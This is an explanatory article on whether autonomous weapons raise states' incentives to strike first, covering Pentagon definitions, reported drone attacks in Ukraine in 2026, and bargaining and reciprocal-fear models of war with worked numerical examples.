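# Autonomous weapons and the incentive to strike first

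## Pre-emption, prevention and weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since about 2016, several researchers in arms control and security studies have argued that such weapons make crises between states more dangerous, because a government that has them, or expects to face them, may see more advantage in attacking first than in waiting. Other researchers think the danger is overstated. The argument takes most of its vocabulary from Cold War nuclear strategy, where some words, especially "pre-emptive", have a narrower meaning than they do in the news.

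### Two reasons to attack first

A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's air strike of 5 June 1967, which destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Clear cases of pre-emption are rare, and historians still dispute how close Egypt was to attacking and how close Israel's leaders thought it was.

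A preventive attack aims to stop an expected shift of power to a rival when no enemy attack is imminent. In June 1981, for example, Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was not about to strike Israel, but the Israeli government feared what Iraq might be able to do some years later.

Pre-emption and prevention concern threats on different timescales. A government considering pre-emption weighs striking now against being struck within hours or days, so better warning and credible reassurance can dissuade it. Prevention is driven by fear of being in a weaker position years from now, which proof that the rival has no immediate plans to attack does little to ease. Autonomous weapons could matter to pre-emption if they can do heavy damage with little warning, and to prevention if a rival is about to field them and its neighbours are not.

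First-strike advantage is how much better a side's prospects in war are if it attacks first than if it is attacked first. This compares two wars, so a state can have a large first-strike advantage and still prefer peace to either. There is a formal condition for when the advantage is large enough to prevent a peaceful settlement.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, and writers often borrow the Pentagon's. The US Defense Department first set out its definition in Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Under that definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". (To engage a target is to attack it.)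 The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which reissued the directive, drops the word "human" and specifies that a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it, as long as it can select and attack targets without further operator input. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then in charge of emerging capabilities policy at the Pentagon, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense.

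In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update the directive again. Public reporting has not made clear whether a new text has replaced the 2023 version.

The 2023 directive permits autonomous weapons but calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most of these weapons twice, before development and again before fielding.

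Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets, and steer itself through the last seconds of flight, but it attacks only what an operator has selected. The operator must select specific targets, such as a particular flotilla of enemy ships, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. So a missile that a soldier sends against three tanks he has picked out on a road is semi-autonomous, while a drone programmed to destroy any tank of that model in the valley is autonomous, even if the two carry the same camera and much the same software. Launching the drone is a kind of pre-delegation, giving subordinates or machines advance authority to fire.

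Automatic defences are harder to classify. Some warships carry guns and missiles that can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a person, who would be too slow. Under the directive's definition these are autonomous weapons supervised by an operator, but the department exempts them from senior review when they protect crewed ships or bases against objects such as missiles. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, prefer to call them automatic. Such systems sit on a ship or a trailer, fire at objects, and repeat preset actions within tight limits, whereas autonomous weapons, as Altmann and Sauer use the term, would operate for long periods in open, changing surroundings and might attack vehicles, buildings or people. They concede that the distinction is not always clear, for instance when a defensive system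 fires back at the source of incoming fire. It is still useful here, because a gun that can hit only what is already flying at its ship cannot carry out a first strike. Large-scale missile defence can encourage one, however, because an attacker may expect it to stop whatever the enemy has left to fire back.

A person steers a remotely piloted drone and chooses its targets from a distance. Both armies in Ukraine also fly semi-autonomous drones, which use AI for the "last mile". The pilot picks the target, then software locks on and flies the drone the final stretch.

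Other military AI, such as decision support systems, does not fire weapons but searches satellite images and other data and flags possible targets for soldiers to judge. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* reports that militaries use such technology in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. A human still decides, but may give the decision little scrutiny because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software that selects targets and decides when to strike them, regardless of which drone or missile carries out the strike. Software that only recommends targets stays outside the directive's definition.

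### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Cold War analysts used "stability" for two things a new weapon can upset. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, defined both in 1985, in passages that Altmann and Sauer quote.

The office defines crisis stability as the degree to which the features of each side's nuclear forces might, in a crisis, "reduce incentives to initiate the use of nuclear weapons". A weapon is destabilising if it adds a significant incentive to attack, especially before anyone has had time to collect reliable information and weigh the options. The idea also applies to conventional forces. In general, a crisis is stable if neither side gains by attacking first. The preamble to the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe commits members to eliminating the capability for surprise attack.

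The advantage of striking first depends a great deal on what the victim has left afterwards. In writing about nuclear strategy, a "first strike" usually means an attack that tries to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be fired. This is a counterforce attack, one aimed at the enemy's weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. To succeed, it must defeat the enemy's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Missile submarines are the classic way to keep that ability because they are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy.

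A change in hardware can destabilize a crisis even if neither government's aims change. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, firing first is a mistake, because a side that fires all its missiles has none left while its enemy still has 50. If every missile carries ten, 20 missiles carry the 200 warheads needed to destroy all 100 silos, and the attacker keeps 80 missiles in reserve. The two forces are still equal, but both governments know that whoever fires first will win the exchange.

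Missiles with several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs) had this effect in the Cold War. Altmann and Sauer write that they dramatically increased fears of a first strike, and with those fears the pressure to launch on warning. Launching on warning means firing after detecting an attack but before it lands, which left 10 to 30 minutes. Use-or-lose pressure like this arises because weapons may be destroyed if they are not fired at once. It can push even a government that does not want war to fire, and it makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

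Arms-race stability concerns the years before a crisis. Under the 1985 definition, it depends on whether one side's deployment is likely to prompt a response from the other, which in turn prompts a still larger deployment from the first. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, described this pressure in March 2016. He said the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions except where events move faster than humans can react, such as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete.

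The two kinds of stability affect each other. The arms race produced MIRVs, which made crises worse, and fear of a first strike was one reason states built nuclear submarines. Altmann and Sauer expect a race in autonomous weapons to be harder to contain than a nuclear one, because makers need no ores or centrifuges and can buy most parts on the civilian market.

### Where deployment stands in late 2026

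On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone on its way to a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for the New York Times that no pilot was steering the drone. Operators had programmed it to fly to the station, but once it got close, it chose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks, which its software had learned to recognise.

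Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times report, gives the reasons for calling the drone autonomous. It flew in a group of about six drones that transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. The computer in the drone that killed the three was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine the terrain images it used to navigate. They also examined code that they said showed which kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

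Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The evidence about the attack is good but has gaps. Nearly all of it comes from Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined the wreckage. Nvidia confirmed that the reporters' photographs showed its product, but those photographs were of two other drones. The three people died because the drone flew into a wall, and nobody has suggested that it selected them as targets. Whether the weapon was autonomous is also open to dispute. The more natural reading of the Pentagon's directive is that it was, because "propane tanks" is a class of targets and no person selected the particular tank. A strict reader could hold that the operator selected the petrol station and the software only chose where to hit it, which would put the drone nearer to the last-mile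 kind.

It may not have been the first autonomous attack to kill anyone. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian drone maker describes a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The account rests on the manufacturer's word, and the test was a one-off. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) quotes a warning from the United Nations and the Red Cross that the world was close to crossing the "moral red line" of autonomous attacks on people. If the test happened as described, it had already crossed that line.

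Both armies are still experimenting. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said his own side was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza's summary, machine vision had until then been used at scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report on the Geneva talks that November, says campaigners against these weapons described their use in "select instances" in conflict zones without a widespread rollout. The campaigners have no motive to play down the threat. We can also learn little from small numbers of cheap drones in the middle of a long war about how two states with large autonomous forces would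 behave in a crisis while still at peace, which is the situation that matters for pre-emption.

Governments are planning for much larger numbers. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability. The command still needs authorisation from Congress. Its name implies more autonomy than its mission statement, which refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", a phrase that also covers remotely piloted drones.

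### The claim and its authors

Altmann and Sauer (2016) made the claim briefly in *Speed Kills*, when they could still write that no one had such weapons. They imagine a severe crisis in which two swarms (large groups of drones that coordinate with one another rather than being steered individually) operate close together. Either could wipe out the other within seconds, so the control software has to fire quickly or lose its weapons, and a glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame might trigger it to fire. They add that swarms are hard to detect and could make disarming surprise attacks possible, perhaps even against nuclear forces. Their 2017 article developed this into a full argument about arms races and crisis instability. Paul Scharre, who had worked on the 2012 directive at the Pentagon, popularised the related fear of a "flash war" in his 2018 book *Army of None*. Interacting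 machines would start and escalate such a war before people could stop them. Horowitz took up the question in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the abstract of a talk on the same theme, lists the two features he examines, faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices.

The claim is disputed, and it combines two risks that can occur separately. A leader might compare the forces on both sides and decide that waiting is too dangerous, or the machines might start shooting by mistake without anyone deciding to attack. Only the first is strictly an incentive to strike first, though fear of the second could add to it. Altmann and Sauer themselves acknowledge that commanders also have a reason to keep a human in the loop, because an autonomous weapon might turn on its own side faster than anyone can intervene.

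## When attacking first beats a peaceful settlement

Even a government with a large first-strike advantage can try to negotiate a settlement, which would spare both sides the losses of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight when they could settle.

He illustrates the problem with two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them ($50 minus the $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. These splits are the bargaining range, the peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to attacking. The range exists because fighting is costly. If a fight cost each person $5 instead of $20, each would hold out for more than $45, and fewer splits would satisfy both.

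### How a first-strike advantage closes the range

Suppose that states A and B both claim a territory, which they can divide in any proportion. A's share is x, a number from 0 to 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A wins with probability p_f if it attacks first and with probability p_s if B attacks first. War also causes losses of c_A to A and c_B to B, measured as fractions of the territory, so a loss of 0.1 is as bad as losing a tenth of the land.

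A war that A starts is worth p_f − c_A to A, where p_f is A's chance of winning everything and c_A is its cost of fighting. A will therefore keep to a settlement only if its share, x, is greater than p_f − c_A. If B starts the war, B wins with probability 1 − p_s, so the war is worth 1 − p_s − c_B to B. B will keep to a settlement only if its share, 1 − x, is greater than that, which means x must be less than p_s + c_B.

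A lasting settlement must then lie between p_f − c_A and p_s + c_B. The width of this range is the combined cost of the war, c_A + c_B, minus the first-strike advantage, p_f − p_s, so such a settlement exists only if the advantage is smaller than the combined cost. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real pair of states.

| Case | p_f | p_s | Cost to each side | A needs more than | B needs A to have less than | Bargaining range |
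|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first-strike advantage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Moderate advantage | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Moderate advantage, cheaper war | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Large advantage, cheap war | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | None |

Suppose each side's chance of winning is 0.6 if it strikes first (p_f) and 0.4 if it strikes second (p_s), and war costs each side 0.15. Both sides then insist on more than 45% of the territory. Those demands add up to 90%, so an even split satisfies both. If p_f is 0.7, p_s is 0.3 and the costs are 0.1 each, both sides insist on more than 60%, and no split can satisfy both.

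Even then, both governments may want peace. If they attack at the same moment with even odds, each can expect 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 each would get from an even split. But a government that breaks the deal and attacks first can expect 0.6. This is a commitment problem, because both sides prefer a deal to war but neither can trust the other to keep it.

Fearon compares two states in this position to two gunslingers. Each gunslinger would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. A sheriff could hold them to a promise to leave each other alone. Without one, neither has much reason to trust the promise, and repeated dealings do not help, because a dead man cannot punish whoever broke it. States also have no one to enforce their promises, but most could survive a surprise attack well enough to hit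 back, and a state with second-strike capability could make the attacker regret it.

### Three meanings of offensive advantage

Fearon points out that saying a weapon favours the attacker can mean at least three things, and only one of them creates the gunslingers' problem.

They may mean that a state is more likely to win if it attacks than if it waits. This is the gap between p_f and p_s, and a large enough gap leaves no settlements in the range. The claim that autonomous weapons are hard to stop is relevant here if, for instance, a swarm could destroy the enemy's drones before they took off. But the weapon has to favour whoever attacks first, not just be effective. If A's drones are better than B's, A is more likely to win whether it attacks or defends, so p_f and p_s rise together and the range moves in A's favour without narrowing. B then has to accept a worse deal or attack before the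 drones arrive, a danger that Robert Powell's models of shifting power address.

An advantage to attackers is easy to confuse with an advantage to whichever side learns to use a weapon first, as Fearon (1997) shows with tanks in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*. Tanks are usually said to have given attackers the advantage in the 1930s, when Germany worked out how to use them before its rivals did. Yet analysts in the 1970s and 1980s thought defenders had the edge between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, even in a purely conventional war dominated by tanks. The German victories may therefore have shown mainly that Germany had learned faster. Similarly, if an army does well with autonomous weapons against an enemy without them, we can learn little from that about whether attackers would have the advantage when both sides have them.

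Attacking can also have lower costs than defending, for example when the fighting wrecks the defender's towns and not the attacker's. Lower costs of attacking narrow the range of possible settlements but cannot close it. If the odds are the same whoever starts, at some probability p, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where c_A and c_B are each side's costs of attacking. This leaves some room for a deal as long as attacking has any cost. Supporters of autonomous weapons say the weapons will need fewer personnel and keep pilots out of harm's way, benefits that Altmann and Sauer describe. These are claims about c, and the savings need not favour the attacker. Fearon gives the example of better medicine, which reduces casualties on both sides. It lowers the costs of war, and so perhaps makes war more likely, without making attack any better relative to defence.

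The third meaning concerns variance, the spread of possible results. Some weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. Governments that care above all about survival dislike that gamble, so greater variance can widen the bargaining range. Fearon's 1997 paper gives the example of a state that values a share x of its region at the square root of x, so it minds losing its last territory more than it enjoys gaining extra. If war brings total victory or elimination with equal chances, fighting is worth 0.5 to this state, the same as holding 25% of the region for certain. If a stalemate that leaves it with half the region is as likely as each of those results, fighting is worth about 0.57, the same as a certain 32%. Between two such states, ignoring other costs, the bargaining range runs from 25% to 75% of the region when war is all or nothing, but only from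 32% to 68% when stalemate is possible.

Critics often call autonomous weapons unpredictable, which could make war either less or more likely. If both governments know that either could lose a battle between swarms badly, the risk should make them more careful. But if each believes its own untested software is superior, they will disagree about the odds. In the $100 example, two people who each feel certain of winning both value the fight at $80, and no split of the $100 can give both that much.

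Two governments that disagree about who would win a war may not be able to settle the disagreement by talking. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct Russia's overconfidence, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and explaining how Japan planned to win might have made it lose. A government with a new targeting algorithm would face much the same difficulty, since showing a rival how the algorithm works could help the rival defeat it.

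There is some historical evidence that stronger offence does not always bring more war. Fearon counts 20 wars between great powers from 1648 to 1789, or 0.14 a year, and only four from 1815 to 1913, or 0.04 a year. Yet offence seems to have been stronger in the later period, when decisive battles replaced long sieges. The median length of wars involving a great power fell from four years in the earlier period to less than ten months in the later one. Fearon suggests that after Napoleon, going to war put rulers at greater risk of losing their thrones, which made them more cautious.

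This compares two periods that differed in many other ways. Fearon also judges the strength of offence by how short and decisive the wars were, and he concedes that this measure can pick up higher variance that does not favour attackers. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) studied Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States and concluded the opposite, that war is more likely when conquest is easy. But he includes diplomacy in the balance between offence and defence. Fearon had objected to an earlier version of this argument because it comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to avoid it.

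### Why an empty range is probably rare

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often eliminate every settlement both sides would prefer to war. If they did, leaders would conclude that one side would always want to attack, whatever deal they reached. He does not find leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when many held extreme views about the benefits of striking first. They had lived at peace with the same military technology before that July. Military worries about who would strike first also arose late in the crisis, and leaders had to weigh them against the political disadvantages of starting the war.

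The same reasoning casts doubt on the strongest claims about autonomous weapons. If two rival swarms left no settlement that both governments would keep, war should break out soon after both sides fielded them, even without a crisis over something else. If the danger arises only in crises, something must change during a crisis, such as where the forces are or what each government expects the other to do.

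Fearon thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides prefer to war, and so make other causes of war more dangerous. If the sides are arguing over something hard to divide, a narrow range may contain no workable division. If they are bluffing about their strength, a demand based on a wrong guess is more likely to fall outside a narrow range. When the range runs from 0.35 to 0.65, a government that demands 0.6 because it has misjudged its rival still gets a deal. When the range runs from 0.49 to 0.51, the same demand can lead to war. On this view, autonomous weapons could matter a good deal even if they never made attack the best choice in every circumstance. A modest first-strike advantage and a modest fall in the cost of war, each harmless on its own, could together eliminate most of the range.

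The decision to attack depends on the odds that leaders believe they face, and leaders have often been wrong about them. Van Evera thinks that easy conquest causes wars, but also that it is "more often imagined than real". *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) lists wars that the attacker expected to win quickly but that lasted for years, including Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980.

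Their own model, which extends later work by Fearon, separates the chance of war from the harm it does. States do best when defence is strong, because they then need few arms to keep the peace. They do worst when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and any war is long and destructive. A very large advantage makes war likely but short, and the winner no longer needs to arm against the loser. Bressler and his co-authors urge caution in using the result.

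### Weapons that spare soldiers

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that a country that replaces soldiers with machines loses fewer of its own people in an offensive war, which makes the war politically easier to wage. This argument has little to do with who strikes first. They expect wars to become more frequent, even if the machines kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. They expect a government to face less anger at home over a war of aggression against a much weaker opponent, and they expect more small clashes between equals, any of which might grow. They think better engineering would not help, because more capable weapons can replace more soldiers.

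In Fearon's terms, this lowers c, which covers all the losses from a war relative to what the winner stands to gain. How far c falls depends on what those other losses are. In a raid on a militia, the lives of the raiding party may be most of c, so sending machines instead can lower it a great deal. In a war between the United States and China, both sides would also lose ships, trade and perhaps cities, and sparing infantry would do little to reduce those losses. A lower c also doesn't by itself give either side a reason to strike first. If p_f and p_s are equal, there is still a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war however far c falls, although it may be very narrow.

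There is some direct evidence that people approve missions more readily when no crew is at risk. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, surveyed three groups, one of them made up of 263 people in India. Its *Proliferated Drones* reports that in all three groups, support for sending an aircraft into a contested area rose significantly when the aircraft was a drone. However, approving such a mission is very different from approving a war, and the people who answer online surveys do not decide whether to start one.

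Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, agrees that wars with lower losses will be more frequent, but he does not expect losses to stay low, because an enemy that gains nothing by destroying robots will attack people instead, such as leaders, allies and civilians. He cites the Somali warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid, who persuaded President Clinton to pull out of Mogadishu by killing 18 Americans. A government that foresaw this would not assume a low c when deciding whether to attack, but governments have wrongly expected past wars to be short, so they may well fail to foresee this too.

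Gartzke also argues that a country which sends machines reveals little about how much it cares about the dispute, since it may be fighting only because it loses little by doing so. Its opponent then has reason to hold out, which prolongs the conflict. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, however, believes that armed drones make threats credible against opponents who have none, even when the country making the threat risks little, according to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. The country might then get its way without attacking. Stanford News reports that she based this on surveys of 259 foreign military officers. Her view fits the bargaining model quite well, because when A expects to lose less by fighting, it demands more in a settlement, and B may decide to concede it.

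Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, gives the best reply to the claim that sparing soldiers leads to war. He accepts that drones encourage governments to use force by putting fewer of their own people at risk. But he finds that drone operations are less likely than similar operations with crewed aircraft to grow into a wider conflict. A government that loses a drone has no dead crew to avenge, so it can more easily choose not to retaliate.

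That reply is persuasive about single incidents but less so about the total amount of war. If drones tripled the number of clashes and halved the chance that each one escalated, there would be 50% more wars. A review of the book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) criticizes Lin-Greenberg for never making this calculation, and notes that he concedes drones reduce the bargaining range. His systematic case studies also end in May 2022, before Iran's drone and missile barrage of April 2024.

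The restraint that Lin-Greenberg describes depends on someone deciding that a lost drone is not worth a war. If a government has already set its autonomous drones to fire back, they may do so before anyone has made that decision.

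## How fear of attack grows when each side expects the other to strike

Two governments that both prefer a settlement to war can still end up fighting because each fears the other will attack first. Fearon's condition leaves out this fear. If the bargaining range is open, each side does better by keeping the deal as long as the other does. But a government that thinks its rival might attack anyway has a reason to attack first, and the rival knows this.

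The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Schelling asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a fight like this, starting from a temptation too small to justify an attack by itself.

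### When fear compounds and when it does not

In his basic model, the answer is mostly no. Each side scores 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it takes the other by surprise, −0.5 if the other surprises it, and 0 if both attack at once, so both want peace. But each has a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, perhaps because its leaders are irrational or someone launches the force by mistake. Both sides know both chances.

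Suppose the chance is 20% for each side. If both intend to keep the peace, each can expect a score of 0.64, while a side that decides to attack can expect only 0.4, so both wait. Each knows that the other is worried about the 20%, but also that 20% is too low to make the other attack, so the worry doesn't make an attack more likely. If the chance is 80%, each side can expect 0.04 from waiting and 0.1 from attacking, so both attack.

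In this example, war becomes certain if either side's chance of attacking for no good reason is above 50%. In general, the threshold is 1 − h, where h is both the value of a successful surprise attack and the harm it does to the victim. If both sides' chances are below the threshold, their fear of each other does not increase the risk of attack. The threshold falls as h rises, so when h is 0.9, any chance above 10% is enough to start a war.

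Schelling found cases in which fear builds up gradually. An armed householder who confronts a burglar is more likely to shoot the more frightened he is, whatever he has decided to do, and his fear makes the burglar more nervous in turn. A government that decides by vote can behave similarly, since each increase in the danger may persuade a few more voters to support an attack.

Schelling's most useful case is an imperfect warning system, which can mistake an enemy aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an enemy aircraft. For a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will sensibly demand less evidence before it fires. That makes it more likely to fire at a seagull, so its rival has good reason to demand less evidence too. Both would be safer if both demanded more, but they would struggle to enforce such an agreement because, as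 Schelling notes, the warning systems' settings "may not be observable". The settings depend partly on how long someone will wait to be sure in a future emergency, which an inspector cannot determine by examining the radar.

### How a few aggressors can frighten everyone else

In Schelling's basic model, each side knows exactly how dangerous the other is. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of formal models, describes what happens when they don't. Each government would lose something by attacking, but its rival cannot observe how much. A few would lose so little that they would attack even a peaceful rival. The rest prefer peace, but if they expect an attack, they want to strike before the enemy does.

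Among these peaceful governments, the ones with the lowest costs attack because they fear the few aggressors. Governments with slightly higher costs then fear both groups and attack too, and so on up the scale. This all happens in the leaders' reasoning, so it need not take any time. Under Baliga and Sjöström's assumptions, the fear spreads to every government, and war is certain even if the share of true aggressors is close to zero. They call this the Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes, who argued that we have to suspect everyone because we cannot tell the wicked from the righteous.

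Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that 5% of governments always attack. The rest vary in their reluctance to attack, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each of these attacks if its reluctance is less than g times the chance that its rival will attack, where g is the first-strike advantage, measured on the same scale as reluctance.

If g is 0.8, a 5% chance of facing a sure attacker is enough to make any government with a cost below 0.04 (0.8 × 0.05) attack. That raises the chance of attack to 8.8%, so governments with costs up to 0.07 attack too. Each step adds less than the one before, and the chance settles near 21%. If g is 0.5, it settles near 9.5%. If g is 1.1, each step adds more than the one before, until the chance reaches 100%.

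For any g below 1, the chance of attack settles at s / (1 − (1 − s)g), where s is the share of governments that always attack.

| Share that always attack | g = 0.5 | g = 0.8 | g = 0.95 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% | 100% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 21% | 51% | 100% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% | 100% |

When g is below 1, the process stops short of certain war because some governments have costs higher than g and would not attack even if they were sure that the rival was about to. Baliga and Sjöström assume that no such governments exist, so every government in their model falls into the trap.

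Most armed rivals are at peace most of the time, so if this model resembles the world at all, g must usually be below 1. In that range, a rise in g matters much more when g is already high. With 5% sure attackers, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about two percentage points to the chance of attack, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds about 17.

Fear can make governments back down instead of becoming more aggressive. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who expects the other to keep going has good reason to swerve. In Baliga and Sjöström's *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), one side's aggression encourages the other's if the losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise, it makes the other side more likely to back down. Critics of autonomous weapons expect them both to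 reduce the losses from war and to reward whoever moves first, in which case each side's aggression would encourage the other's. If only one of those expectations is right, this escalation may not start.

### Autonomy is invisible from outside

The same armed drone can wait for a person to approve each attack or attack on its own, depending only on its software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues that this makes it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously. Armed forces would be very unlikely to let foreign inspectors read the control program. Even if they did, they could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors left. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) makes a similar point about checking which AI model a weapon runs.

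Drones that can work with or without an operator are already in use. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes aircraft that can finish a mission after Russian jamming cuts them off from their operator.

Older arms control agreements were easier to verify. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors could tell the two apart by physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable way to check an AI system. Outsiders sometimes learn how a weapon works after it has been fired. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable object-recognition code in the wreckage of a drone that had killed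 three people.

A state would find it harder to hide that it had developed such software at all. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of these weapons, warns in *Working Paper #2* (2018) that states could secretly prepare autonomous modes for weapons they had declared to be under human control. But it adds that a militarily powerful system would probably need large-scale testing, which would be difficult to conceal. A rival that watched the tests would know that the autonomous mode existed. During a crisis, though, it would most want to know whether the other side had switched that mode on, and it still would not know that.

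In the example above, this uncertainty affects g first. Suppose g is 0.5 against a rival whose drones wait for human approval and 1.1 against one whose drones do not. Two governments that kept the approval step, and could prove it, would face a 9.5% chance of attack. If neither can prove it, and each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has removed the step, each will act as if g were 0.8. The chance of attack then rises to 21%, although both have kept a human in charge. Two governments that have both removed the step would be certain to fight if each knew this about the other, but the same uncertainty lowers the risk to 21%. So governments that have kept the approval step have the most to gain from inspections.

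Hidden autonomy can also raise s, the chance that the rival attacks regardless of what anyone else does. The arithmetic is the same whether the cause is an aggressive leader or faulty software. If fear of malfunctions raises s from 5% to 10% while g is 0.8, the chance of attack rises from 21% to 36%, and most of the increase comes from governments reacting to one another.

Replacing soldiers with machines could also lower the cost of attacking, even without secrecy. If every peaceful government's cost fell by a fifth, so that costs ranged from 0 to 0.8, a g of 0.8 would be enough to make war certain.

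Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real pair of states, so each government must rely on its own beliefs about them, which may be badly wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", so rivals are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects people to overrate a new military technology at first and often to underrate it later. During the early hype, governments could fear a first-strike advantage that did not exist. Horowitz also argues that militaries have strong incentives to keep humans involved, especially with nuclear weapons, because they want weapons that work and that they control. A rival that understood this might worry less, putting the probability of a missing approval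 step well below 50%.

### Showing restraint

The cascade depends on governments being unable to tell a frightened rival from an aggressive one. A peaceful government can sometimes show its intentions by not mobilising its army. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model, based on work by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which only a side that has mobilised can attack and each side can see whether the other has mobilised. If governments that would attack in any case are rare enough, those most reluctant to fight choose not to mobilise. They risk disaster if the rival is an aggressor, but a frightened rival sees that it is safe and stays at peace. When both sides mobilise, each takes the other's preparations as a sign that it may attack, and they fight.

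A government can show restraint by not mobilising its army, because mobilisation is slow and conspicuous. If armed drones are already within range of their targets and need only a software update to attack, a rival cannot see the government's decision not to send it. The government would have to show restraint physically, for example by basing short-range drones too far from the border to reach it.

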